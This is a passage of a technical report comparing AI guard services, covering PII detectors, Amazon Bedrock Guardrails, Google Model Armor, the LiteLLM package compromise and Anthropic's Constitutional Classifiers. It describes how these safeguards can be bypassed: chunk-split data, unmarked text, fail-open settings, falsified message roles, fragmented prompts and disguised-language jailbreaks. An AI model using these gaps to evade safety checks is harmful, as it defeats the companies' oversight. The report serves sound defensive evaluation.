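| AI4Privacy | Synthetic personal data | 86% | 85% |
| Kiji, English | Customer support | 46% | 84% |
| Gretel, English | Financial documents | 64% | 49% |
| SPY, medical part | Medical consultations | 32% | 82% |

The precision on SPY is probably too low, because SPY labels only data about the person asking the question, so redacting the name of that person's doctor counts as an error. Recall on legal and medical text also varies between studies. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, measured only 64% to 67% for OpenAI's filter.

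Even so, Privacy Filter did better than Presidio with default settings on every personal-data benchmark where Uppala compared them. On AI4Privacy, its F1 score was 86%, against 43% for Presidio. In the English customer-support texts, the filter scored 98% on email addresses but only 39% on people's names and 30% on postal addresses. Consistent replacement therefore solves only part of the problem in the Maria and Jonas example, because the guard has to find their names first. If it replaces Maria's name in four places and misses the fifth, the provider may be able to work out who the other four refer to.

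Misses also add up over a conversation. If misses are independent, a guard with 85% recall has about a one in five chance of catching every one of ten pieces of personal data.

Most of these tests use synthetic text full of personal data, whereas most real messages contain none. Hsu and Berlin therefore set the detectors' thresholds using 100,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection. For each category of data, they allowed a detector to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of the conversations. With a dozen categories, this limit still allows false alarms in up to 1.2% of conversations.

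Hsu and Berlin used a language model to relabel the AI4Privacy dataset. Under the new labels, at this setting, Cisco's detector flagged 92% of the texts with social security numbers, and NVIDIA's flagged 49%. Under the original labels, the same output from Cisco's detector scored 24%. Relabeling therefore changed Cisco's score by 68 or 69 points, more than the 43-point gap between the two detectors.

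The original labels include many values that nothing in the text identifies, such as the "passport number" in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" It seems fair not to expect a detector to find that, but the new labels are also disputable. In a sample of disagreements in AI4Privacy, two other language models agreed with the new labels in only 68% and 72% of cases. Cisco trained its detector on labels made in the same way as the new ones, which gives it an advantage under them, but it also had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons under the original labels.

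According to *REDACT* (2026), which presents a new multilingual benchmark, earlier public benchmarks also don't distinguish data that a text discloses from data it only mentions, such as a made-up number in a set of instructions. Redacting made-up numbers protects nobody and may make the instructions useless.

These studies all measure detection. None of them had a model answer the redacted text, so they don't show how much redaction harms the answers. The harm probably depends on the task. A model can summarise a complaint without the customer's name, but it can't work out whether a notice period has expired if the guard has removed the date. Guards may often remove dates by mistake. In a small test of Privacy Filter on 100 synthetic samples, *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* found that dates made up 44.5% of the false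 positives. A company can measure the effect on its own chatbot by comparing its answers to the same questions with and without redaction.

### When harmless details identify someone

Even a detector that never misses a name can leave a person identifiable. Suppose a user mentions in one message that he teaches chemistry, complains in another about the buses in his town of 30,000 people, and asks in a third for a recipe from Iceland, where he grew up. Thousands of people fit each detail on its own, and none of the messages contains a name or number that an entity detector would normally redact. But if the town has ten chemistry teachers, probably only one of them is from Iceland.

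Stricter redaction isn't a good solution because the guard would have to remove every job, town and country, which would stop the model from answering many ordinary questions. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person, and warns against treating the filter's output as anonymous.

To catch this, a guard would have to consider the details together. A language model acting as judge could in principle read the whole transcript and estimate how many people fit the description. But a guard that analyses only the newest message never processes all three details together, while the model's provider receives them all in the transcript.

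If the details are spread across separate conversations, even the full transcript of one chat won't contain them all. The provider may still be able to combine them if each conversation contains the same substitute for the user's phone number.

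## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: how much history to send, and how to screen a streamed answer

Amazon Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that runs language models from many companies, and Bedrock Guardrails is its guard. A company can attach a guardrail to its model calls on Bedrock or call the guard separately, including for models hosted elsewhere. CrowdStrike's boundary rule fixes which messages AIDR analyses, but Amazon leaves that choice to the application. Amazon charges by the amount of text, so checking more history costs more.

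### Two ways to call the guard

ApplyGuardrail is the older of the two separate calls. The company first creates a guardrail, a stored policy with an ID and a version number. The policy can cover harmful content, prompt attacks, topics the chatbot should avoid, forbidden words and personal data. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), the application then sends the text with its source set to "INPUT" for text from a user or "OUTPUT" for text from a model. The guard checks the text without calling the model, so a company can screen a question before searching its documents for an answer.

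The text goes into content blocks, which AWS's *apply_guardrail* says can carry optional qualifiers, such as "grounding_source" for reference text and "query" for the user's question. The guard's grounding check uses these qualifiers to test whether an answer agrees with the reference text and is relevant to the question. Without them, it has nothing to compare the answer with. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* warns that its gateway sends only the model's reply by default, so a grounding policy never blocks anything.

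The blocks don't have a field for the speaker's role. An application that sends a whole transcript in one call has to choose a single source for all of it, so the guard would check the model's old replies under the rules for user input, or the user's messages under the rules for model output. Judging by AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* reference page, the request also has no field for a user or a session, so nothing in it links one call to another.

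In one of AWS's examples, the text is "Hi, my name is Zaid. Which car brand is reliable?" If the policy bans the topic of cars, the guard returns the company's standard refusal. If the policy only masks names, the guard returns the text with {NAME} in place of "Zaid". The action field is "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED" in both cases, so a program that treats every intervention as a block would throw away a usable question.

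The difference is in the assessments, which list what each filter found and did. They also contain the original name, so logs that include them can hold unredacted data, as AIDR's logs can. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* warns about this for the equivalent record in its chat interface.

In June 2026, AWS added a second call, InvokeGuardrailChecks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) presents it as a tool for agents. An agent may take dozens of steps to answer one request, and the steps carry different risks. The application lists the checks it wants in each call and doesn't need a stored guardrail. For example, the application might check for prompt attacks in a web page the agent has just fetched, and for personal data in the final answer.

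InvokeGuardrailChecks returns scores between 0 and 1 and never blocks or edits anything. The application determines which scores are too high and how to handle them. This allows more options, such as a retry or a human review, than a fixed policy does.

The new call accepts messages with roles, so an application can pass on the conversation it has built for the model with little or no change, according to AWS's *Concepts*. For personal data, the response gives the message and the character positions, so the application can redact the data itself. For harmful content and prompt attacks, the response format in AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* has only one score per category. If a transcript of twenty turns scores 0.91 for jailbreaking, the response doesn't show which message caused the score.

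An attacker could also falsify a role, labelling an injection as a system message to get it past the prompt-attack check. To prevent this, LiteLLM submits all input to this call as user content.

### What it costs to check the transcript again

AWS charges per text unit of up to 1,000 characters and rounds up, so it bills a text of 5,600 characters as six units. The prices below are per 1,000 text units and come from AWS's price list, *Amazon Bedrock*.

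| Check | ApplyGuardrail | InvokeGuardrailChecks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | $0.15, including prompt attacks | $0.07 |
| Prompt attacks alone | Not available | $0.08 |
| Denied topics | $0.15 | Not available |
| Personal data | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Customer's own patterns and word lists | Free | Not available |

If every turn adds *u* units and the guard checks only the new text, it processes *uT* units over a conversation of *T* turns. If the guard checks the whole transcript each time, it processes *u* units in the first turn, 2*u* in the second, and so on up to *Tu* in the last, for a total of *uT*(*T*+1)/2.

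An application could also send a fixed number of recent turns, which limits the cost of each check however long the conversation gets. The table compares these options for 20 turns of one unit each, assuming the company uses ApplyGuardrail's filters for harmful content, denied topics and personal data. Together, these filters cost $0.40 per 1,000 units.

| Text checked in each turn | Units per conversation | Cost of a million conversations |
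|---|---|---|
| New text only | 20 | $8,000 |
| Last five turns | 90 | $36,000 |
| Whole transcript | 210 | $84,000 |

The gap is probably smaller for short messages. Twenty turns of 300 characters cost 20 units if the guard checks each one separately, because every check costs at least one unit. Checking the whole transcript at every turn costs 72 units if AWS rounds up once per call rather than once per message. The price list doesn't specify which method applies.

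The language model's input costs grow in the same way. How much the guard adds to the bill, relative to those costs, depends on the model. At about four characters per token, the guard's $0.40 per 1,000 units is $1.60 per million tokens. In its eastern US regions, Bedrock charges $0.22 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna and $5.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the guard costs about seven times as much as Luna for the same text but less than a third as much as Sol. Bedrock charges a tenth of the input price when these models read history from a cache, but the guard's price list has no discount for text it has checked before.

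AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% price cut for the content filters, which implies that they previously cost $0.75 per 1,000 units.

Rescanning also uses up a company's quota. AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) lists limits of 50 ApplyGuardrail calls per second in two US regions and up to 200 text units per second for several filters. A company that sends one new text unit per call can make all 50 calls, but if it sends a 20-unit transcript each time, it reaches the 200-unit limit after ten. For InvokeGuardrailChecks, AWS's *Quotas* lists a default of 1,500 requests per minute, or 25 per second on average, and AWS allows at most ten content blocks in a message.

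The main reason to pay for the history is that context can change a verdict. In the bug report *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a developer complained that two guards in the web software Drupal received the whole chat but read only the last message, so they couldn't connect a follow-up with what came before.

Even a guard that receives the history may miss that connection. A filter for insults or card numbers will mostly find the same things when it rescans old messages. Before a company pays ten times as much, it should test whether its filters catch more in full transcripts than in single messages.

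LiteLLM offers a cheaper way to cover all the text. Its gateway can store a hash of each piece of text that has passed the guard, for 24 hours by default, and send only new or edited text in later turns. The guard is still stateless because the gateway stores the hashes. This method also catches changes to old messages, which a check on the newest message alone would miss. However, the guard checks new text without its context, so LiteLLM recommends full scans for policies that need context. The option also doesn't apply to policies that mask text.

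### Marking the text to check

Companies that run models on Bedrock can attach a guardrail to the model call. In Converse, Bedrock's chat interface, the guardrail checks every message in the request by default, including the history. It doesn't check the system prompt unless the developer marks it.

The developer can limit the check to certain text by wrapping it in a "guardContent" block. In AWS's example, a user has already received a list of pop songs and now asks for heavy metal. Only the new request is in a guardContent block, so the guard checks it and skips the earlier exchange, but the model still receives everything. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a setting that does this automatically for the latest user message.

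If any block in the messages is marked, the guard checks only the marked blocks. A developer who marks one paragraph to make sure the guard checks it therefore leaves the rest unchecked. If an application stores messages with their marks, the guard checks them again when the application resends them as history. The application should remove the marks before storing each message.

AWS's guide contradicts itself on whether the guard checks unmarked text. It first says that the guard skips such text entirely, but later says that a word filter would still find the forbidden word "background" in an unmarked sentence. Developers can check their own setup with the coverage figures in the guard's response. In one of AWS's examples, the guard checked 39 of 72 characters, which is the length of the marked request.

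A guardrail attached to a Converse call doesn't evaluate tool definitions, the arguments of a tool call or the results a tool returns, and marking can't change that. In the HR example, it would miss the social security numbers in the record from hr-lookup, although it could still catch them in the model's reply. To screen the record itself, the application would have to send it to the guard in a separate call. LiteLLM checks tool results by default when it calls ApplyGuardrail, and can also submit tool calls and descriptions as ordinary text.

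### When a blocked message stays in the history

Checking the whole transcript can also make a chatbot unusable after one blocked question. In another AWS example, a user asks how to invest for a retirement income of $5,000 a month, and the guard blocks the question because the company doesn't allow financial advice. If the user then asks about opening hours and the application sends the blocked question along with the new one, the guard will probably block the request again because of the first question. The same can happen with every later question.

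Because the guard checks every message by default, a blocked user message left in the history can cause follow-up questions to be blocked too. AWS's guide to Converse doesn't describe this problem. According to Strands Agents, the Strands toolkit avoids it by overwriting the blocked message in the history. It does this by default for user input but not for model output.

The company pays for the guard on each of these repeated blocks, but not for the model, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. As the conversation grows, each harmless question would therefore cost more to screen than the last and get the same refusal.

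Marking only the newest message also prevents the repeated blocks, but the model still receives the blocked question in the history. If the user writes "Please answer my earlier question", the guard checks only that sentence, and the model may give the financial advice. A check on the reply could catch that advice. Overwriting the blocked question is safer because the model doesn't receive it. If the block was a false alarm, however, the model loses a legitimate message and the user has to rephrase it.

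LiteLLM's hashes don't solve the problem. The gateway stores them only after a scan passes, so it would send a blocked message to the guard again on every later turn.

The model's refusal can also trigger the guard. In a sample log from Strands, a user asks for help making a bomb and the model declines. The guard, which only records findings in this example, flags both the request and the refusal, because the refusal mentions explosives. If an application overwrites the user's message but keeps such a refusal in the history, the guard may therefore still block later requests. Replacing both with neutral text that doesn't name the forbidden topic is better.

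### Screening an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text in small chunks while the model is still generating it. Screening a streamed answer therefore requires either delaying the text or letting some of it through unchecked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a mode for each.

In synchronous mode, the default, Bedrock holds back one or more chunks until the guard has checked them. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk to the user immediately and runs the guard in the background. If the guard finds a violation, Bedrock blocks the remaining chunks, but the user may already have read the harmful part.

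Redaction works only in synchronous mode, because the guard has to replace a phone number before the user sees it. In asynchronous mode, the number may already be on the screen. A company that switches to asynchronous mode to make its chatbot faster therefore loses redaction.

Suppose the policy masks phone numbers and the model writes "You can call Ms Keller at 202-555-0155 after nine". The first chunk ends with "202-555-" and the second begins with "0155". A guard that checks each chunk separately would probably not recognise either half as a phone number, so the user would see the whole number.

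In synchronous mode, the guard can mask the number if Bedrock holds both chunks at once. If Bedrock has already released the first chunk, the guard can at best remove the last four digits. AWS doesn't specify how much text Bedrock holds, or whether it includes the end of one chunk in the next check. A company can test this by having the model repeat a made-up number at many positions in a long answer.

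In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends both chunks straight to the user, and the guard can't mask anything. If the policy blocks phone numbers instead of masking them, Bedrock stops the answer once the guard has found the number. By then, the user may already have received everything except "after nine".

An application that calls ApplyGuardrail itself has to decide where to split the text into batches. An AWS blog post, republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024), suggests batches of about 1,000 characters, since a smaller batch costs the same. It advises developers to avoid splitting words or sentences and to carry over context from the previous batch. The post's sample code skips both steps for simplicity. It starts each batch with only new text, so a developer who copies it will miss a phone number split between two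 batches.

The application can fix this by holding back the end of each batch. For example, it can check 1,000 characters, release the first 900 and add the last 100 to the next batch. Any phone number that is cut off at the end of one batch will be complete in the next check, before the user has seen any of it. Each later check covers only 900 new characters, so the cost rises by about 11%.

An overlap of 100 characters works for phone numbers and addresses, but an answer that only becomes financial advice over several paragraphs has to be checked whole. LiteLLM therefore withholds a streamed answer by default until the guard has checked all of it, then shows it all at once, which removes the benefit of streaming. If a model writes 250 characters per second, the user waits 16 seconds for a 4,000-character reply, plus the time for the check. In a sample response from AWS, a check on a short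 prompt took 240 milliseconds, so most of the wait comes from the model's writing speed.

LiteLLM can also stream the text to the user and check everything written so far at regular intervals. This catches a number split between chunks, though the user may already have seen it. It can be expensive, because every check includes all the earlier text. In this mode, LiteLLM checks every five chunks by default. If a chunk contains four characters, a reply of 4,000 characters needs 200 checks and costs 500 text units, compared with four units for a single check at the end. LiteLLM recommends the single check to companies that don't need to stop an answer midway, though it runs after the user has read the whole reply.

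Longer intervals between checks reduce the number of calls but delay the block. Bedrock's service for agents applies the guard every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, or about 80 calls for a 4,000-character reply. If AWS bills each call as a separate text unit, checking the reply costs 20 times as much as it would in batches of 1,000 characters. If each call contains only the newest 50 characters, the guard checks less than a full sentence at a time.

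## Google Model Armor: enforcing policy at the gateway

Model Armor is Google Cloud's guard API. An application can call it directly, as with AIDR or Bedrock Guardrails. A company can also attach it to the network services that already carry its model traffic, which then enforce the verdict without any change to the applications. A check at the gateway covers every application behind it, including those whose developers did not consider security. But the gateway has less information than the application, and a fault in the gateway affects all the applications at once.

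### Templates, calls and verdicts

A company configures Model Armor with templates, which list the filters to run and set the confidence level at which most of them report a match. The filters cover harmful content, prompt injection and jailbreaks, personal data, and malicious web addresses. "High" is the most lenient setting because it flags only near-certain violations, while "Low and above" flags anything slightly suspicious. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends separate templates for prompts and responses, much like AIDR's input and output policies.

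Model Armor also has separate calls for prompts and responses. Each reply gives an overall result and shows, for every filter, whether it ran and whether it found a match. A program that reads both fields can tell a skipped check from a clean one, which wasn't possible with AIDR's sample response.

Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* tells developers to send only the user's newest message, without the history or the system prompt. Model Armor screens each prompt and response as a single turn, so it would probably let through all four of the contractor's questions about payroll. Adding the history may not help, since Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, the manual for a third-party gateway that can call Model Armor, warns that combining several messages reduces accuracy.

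### Inspect only, or inspect and block

Inspect-only mode is meant for trials, like Lakera's Detect mode. It logs violations without stopping traffic, and the log is its only output, so the mode is useless unless the company has turned on Cloud Logging. In inspect-and-block mode, Model Armor also returns a block verdict, and the calling service has to stop the message.

An example from Apigee, Google's API gateway, shows why a trial period is worthwhile. The template in Google Cloud's *Get started with Apigee Model Armor policies* sets the prompt-injection filter to "Low and above". When a user writes "I want to hurt myself", both the harmful-content filter and the prompt-injection filter report a match, although the user isn't trying to override any instructions. The overview recommends starting the prompt-injection filter at "High" or "Medium and above" to avoid such false alarms.

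### Minimum settings for a whole organisation

A company can set minimum requirements for templates, called floor settings, across the whole organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. For example, if the organisation requires prompt-injection detection at "Medium and above", Model Armor rejects a new template that flags only high-confidence injections. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, this check applies when someone creates or edits a template, so an older, weaker template may stay in use. The check also doesn't cover the settings for personal data.

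A project's own floor settings override the organisation's, because the lower level takes precedence when two levels conflict. A project can also disable the inherited settings altogether. A company that wants a real minimum therefore has to restrict who may change floor settings.

Floor settings can also screen traffic directly, but only for Gemini models and Google's own MCP servers, and each project has to turn this on. The command for Gemini in Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* starts in inspect-only mode. Until an operator changes that mode, Model Armor blocks nothing, and without logging it also leaves no record.

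If a request to Gemini names a template, that template overrides the floor settings for that request. The template must still meet the minimum set by the floor settings, but Google Cloud describes this minimum in terms of detection thresholds. A company should therefore test whether a developer can avoid a block by naming a template that meets the thresholds but inspects traffic without blocking it.

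### Where the check can run

| Where the check runs | What stops a blocked message | If Model Armor fails |
|---|---|---|
| In the application, through the API | The application's own code | The developer decides |
| Load balancer | The load balancer, with an HTTP 403 error | Traffic stops by default, but the operator can let it through |
| Apigee | The Apigee proxy, with an error message | Traffic stops in the sample policy |
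| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | The platform, giving "MODEL_ARMOR" as the reason | Traffic usually continues unscreened |

Calling the API from the application gives the developer the most control. The application can check text at any point, choose a template for each user, or ask the user to rephrase. But the developer has to write and maintain that code.

Companies that run open models on their own servers can set up a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers, to send prompts and responses to Model Armor. They write a condition that selects which requests to check, and can assign a different template to each model.

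With Apigee, the operator specifies where in the request Model Armor will find the prompt. The sample policy takes the last part of the last message, so if a user's message arrives as two text parts, Model Armor would check only the second. For a response, the sample sends Model Armor both the response and the user's prompt.

Companies use Google's Gemini models through Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The platform's integration with Model Armor can't redact messages. Even if a template masks card numbers, Model Armor doesn't pass the masked text back to the platform. In inspect-and-block mode, it blocks the whole message, so a customer who mentions her card number has to write the message again.

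### What a company gains at the gateway

The main advantage of a gateway, as in the HR example, is that it doesn't depend on every developer remembering every check. Suppose a company has 40 applications, each built by a different team with a 95% chance of placing all its checks correctly. If the teams' mistakes are independent, the chance that all 40 get it right is 13%. With a gateway, only one team has to get it right, though its mistakes affect all 40 applications.

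A gateway can also apply one policy to models from different providers. Google Cloud's *Overview* of the integrations lists "all models and all clouds" for Apigee, including models on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. When the security team tightens a template, the change applies to every application that uses it, without a new release.

The company also gets one audit record. Apigee logs which filters matched in each check and what happened to the message, according to InfoQ (2025). Google's central security console, Security Command Center, lists violations from several kinds of gateway. If each application did its own checks, an investigator might have to collect logs from 40 teams, each with its own format.

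Kong reports, however, that Google's floor settings can conflict with Kong's own Model Armor check. It recommends turning the floor settings off because they fail in some modes, such as streaming, and block Kong's analytics. But this also removes the floor settings' protection from any applications in the same project that call Gemini without going through Kong.

### What the gateway lacks

The gateway usually has no information about an application's purpose. A company might reasonably want a coding assistant to reject "I want to hurt myself" and show a helpline number. A counselling chatbot has to answer that message, and an error from the gateway is about the worst reply it could give. If both applications use the same model, a load balancer that assigns templates by model will apply the same template to both. The operator can separate them, for instance by giving each its own web address,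 but someone has to tell the operator that they need different rules.

The user's role is missing too, unless the application passes it on. A payroll clerk may need to see social security numbers that a contractor shouldn't. The sample calls to Model Armor contain the text to check but nothing about the user. An application could send the role with each request, and the gateway could use it to choose a template. Apigee's sample policies already choose a template by region. The gateway would then have to make sure that the role comes from the application, since a user who could set it could claim to be a payroll clerk.

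Tools that run on the user's computer are harder to cover. Suppose an agent on an employee's laptop reads a contract and then deletes a folder. The gateway receives the contract only when the agent sends it to the model. It may also receive the model's instruction to delete the folder, but it can't confirm that the agent carried it out. A check inside the agent can stop the deletion just before it happens and use details such as whether a backup exists.

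Google has extended Model Armor's coverage of agents. An earlier edition of Google Cloud's *Overview* stated that the integration with Gemini Enterprise, a workplace assistant, checked only the user's first prompt and the final answer. The current edition also lists intermediate steps, such as web search results, as covered for Gemini Enterprise and Apigee. Companies should still test their own setup, because Apigee's sample policy reads a field named "text", while Gemini's request format puts tool results in a different field, so the sample may miss them.

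### Traffic that misses the check

A gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. A developer with her own key for a model provider can call the provider directly, and an employee can paste a customer list into a chatbot on his phone. For applications on Google's cloud, a company can route outgoing traffic through Secure Web Proxy, which Google Cloud lists among the services that can call Model Armor. The proxy doesn't cover the employee's phone, because the phone's traffic never enters the company's cloud network.

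Storing the provider's keys only in the gateway also keeps applications on the intended route, because an application without a key can't call the provider directly. This works for the company's accounts, but it doesn't stop a developer from opening a private account.

Some traffic passes through the gateway unchecked. At the load balancer, Model Armor doesn't screen streamed responses, according to Google Cloud's *Configure an extension to call a Google service*, so a company's response template would never apply to its streaming chatbot. The integration with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform doesn't cover streaming either. If a request asks the model for several alternative answers, the load balancer's integration checks only the first.

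The condition that selects requests can also leave gaps. In the sample configuration, it matches only the address for Chat Completions. If a developer moves an application to the Responses API, which uses a different address, its requests would go to the model unchecked. The application would still work, so the company might not notice. Before relying on a gateway, a company should test every application, with and without streaming, by sending a harmless message that the policy forbids.

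### When the guard is down

Suppose a company sends 10 million requests a day and the guard is down 0.1% of the time. On average, 10,000 requests a day arrive while it is down. A guard that fails open lets them through unscreened, and one that fails closed refuses them.

How much this matters depends on how well the guard performs when it is working. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the guard has 90% recall and a 3% false positive rate, as in the earlier example.

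| Per day | While the guard is working | Added by failing open | Added by failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that reach the model | About 10,000 | 90 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused | About 297,000 | 0 | 9,900 |

The 10,000 unscreened requests include 100 harmful ones, and the guard would have caught 90 of them. With these numbers, improving the detector slightly would help more than choosing correctly between failing open and failing closed.

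The averages are misleading, though, because outages aren't spread evenly. Over a year, 0.1% comes to almost nine hours. If those hours all fall on one day, failing closed takes down every chatbot and agent behind the gateway until the guard recovers, while failing open leaves about 3.65 million requests unscreened. Someone who notices that the guard is down, or who can overload it, can also time harmful requests for the outage, so their share of traffic may then be far above 1%.

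On Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google has chosen to skip the check and let the request continue if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. Google Cloud acknowledges that this "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses", and its guide describes no setting to make the platform fail closed. The platform also skips the check in any region where Model Armor isn't available, so every request it handles there goes unscreened. Some errors do stop the request, for example if Model Armor is available in a region but the company's template doesn't exist there.

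When the platform skips the check, the application still gets an ordinary answer. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, points out that a response without a block signal doesn't prove that any screening took place. The guide recommends turning on logging and counting skipped checks separately from clean results.

The load balancer fails closed by default, which Google Cloud's guide recommends when security has priority. But both sample configuration files in the guide set "failOpen: true", so an operator who copies either one gets a load balancer that fails open. The operator also sets how long the load balancer waits for a verdict, between 10 and 1,000 milliseconds. The guide gives Model Armor's latency as approximately 250 milliseconds but doesn't name a test behind this figure. If that figure is about right, a limit of 100 milliseconds, set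 to keep a chatbot fast, would make most checks time out. With "failOpen: true", most of the traffic would then go through unscreened even though Model Armor was working normally.

A low quota can have the same effect. Ten million requests a day is about 6,900 a minute, or 13,900 checks a minute if Model Armor screens both prompts and responses. The default quota is 1,200 per minute for each project. If a company forgot to request more and its load balancer failed open on quota errors as it does on other failures, more than 90% of the checks would be skipped. Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform is safer in this case because its inspect-and-block mode reports quota errors to the application. If a central gateway makes every call from the same project, one busy application can also use up the quota for all the others.

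The load balancer's setting applies to each group of requests separately, so a company can let a chatbot that suggests lunch menus fail open while making an agent that changes bank details fail closed. A gateway could also fall back on its own pattern checks during an outage. These would still catch most card numbers, but not a prompt injection.

### The gateway as a target

A gateway handles every prompt and answer in readable form. If the company logs full text, it also builds an archive of everything its employees and customers have typed. Many gateways also hold the credentials for the models. In the Apigee tutorial, the proxy gets the access token for Gemini, so the application doesn't need one. This helps keep applications on the intended route, but anyone who takes over the gateway can read the traffic and use the models at the company's expense. The tutorial's test requests don't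 identify the caller to the proxy, so a company that builds on the tutorial has to add its own access check.

In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the open-source gateway LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies them as versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, published on 24 March. Both contained code that collected passwords, API keys and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in its release process.

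Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), a software developer, reports an outside analysis of PyPI's download data that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the index and quarantined the packages itself, so its figures are probably the most reliable. The number of affected companies is unknown, but it must be much smaller than the number of downloads because automated systems often install the same package many times a day.

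LiteLLM told anyone who had installed either version to treat every credential on that machine as stolen and replace it. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's own account of the incident, it asked users to check any installation made before 16:00 UTC that day, by which time the packages had been deleted. LiteLLM also replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and paused new releases. On 30 March it announced a clean version, 1.83.0, built with a new release process.

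The incident shows how valuable a gateway's credentials are to an attacker, but avoiding gateways would not necessarily have protected a company. LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected, as were customers who ran its official gateway image, because that image uses fixed versions of its components. Many developers, however, use LiteLLM as a library inside their applications, sometimes without knowing it. Willison reports an analysis that found 2,337 other packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted a malicious version. A company that put its checks in each application instead of a gateway could have installed the malicious code in many places, and would have had to find them all.

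A guard wouldn't have helped either, since it checks the text of prompts and responses, not the software that carries them. The effective protection was to install only a version that someone had already checked. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the newest version. It advises developers to use lock files, which record the exact version and a checksum of each package, and to wait a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions.

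Waiting also delays security fixes. LiteLLM 1.82.6, for example, was safe from the attack but lacks the patch for the Responses format that came in 1.90.4. PyPI therefore recommends letting security fixes through early.

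## Anthropic's classifiers: judging an answer with or without its question

Google's Model Armor checks a prompt and its response in separate calls. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also used separate checks in its first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025. They were meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Both versions run inside Anthropic's own service, so customers can't call them the way they call AIDR or Bedrock Guardrails. But Anthropic published test results for both, so we can estimate what a guard gains by reading the question along with the answer.

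### Separate checks in 2025

The classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained to recognise forbidden content. A constitution, which is a list of rules in ordinary language, defines what is forbidden and what is allowed. In the chemical weapons example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household products.

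To produce training data, the team had a model without safety training write questions for each category and then answer them. They translated and paraphrased these examples and added known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers would recognise the same content in many forms. Including harmless categories improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that better distinguishes harmless content can use a stricter threshold without blocking more ordinary questions.

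The input classifier read the conversation before the model answered. The output classifier read only the answer, as the model wrote it. After each token, it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the stream once the estimate passed a threshold. In a test with 10,000 attack outputs, 1.17% already contained harmful information when the output classifier stopped them.

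Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten target questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so it was far too strict for real use.

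The team then built a version that needed less computing, with a constitution limited to chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it required 23.7% more computing than the model alone. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier system, not this one. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later summary, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty. Sharma and colleagues report none, so the jailbreak probably came from a later round.

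A working chemist would have been refused far more often than the average across all traffic. The cheaper version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are at graduate level.

### Why the answer needs its question

Suppose a manager asks an HR assistant about Maria Keller, and it replies "Yes, since March". The reply is harmless if he asked whether she works in the Leipzig office, but it discloses private health information if he asked whether she is pregnant. A classifier that reads only the reply has to give the same verdict in both cases.

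A guard has to read the question about the pregnancy and the answer "Yes, since March" together to find the violation, because neither breaks the rule by itself. Checking the question separately doesn't solve this, since the company may want to let it through and have the assistant reply that it doesn't share such information. AIDR's conversation boundary rule would cause the same difficulty.

Attackers can create such pairs on purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the older design. Some attackers got a request past the input classifier by scattering it in fragments across a long, harmless-looking text. Others had the model answer in disguised language that was sometimes impossible to interpret without the prompt. These methods also make the model worse at the task. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions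 fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two suggests that other attacks could harm the answers less.

The team's solution is an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks each new part of the answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes. The team needed no special training for this and simply gave the existing input classifier the answers as well.

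The team compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate.

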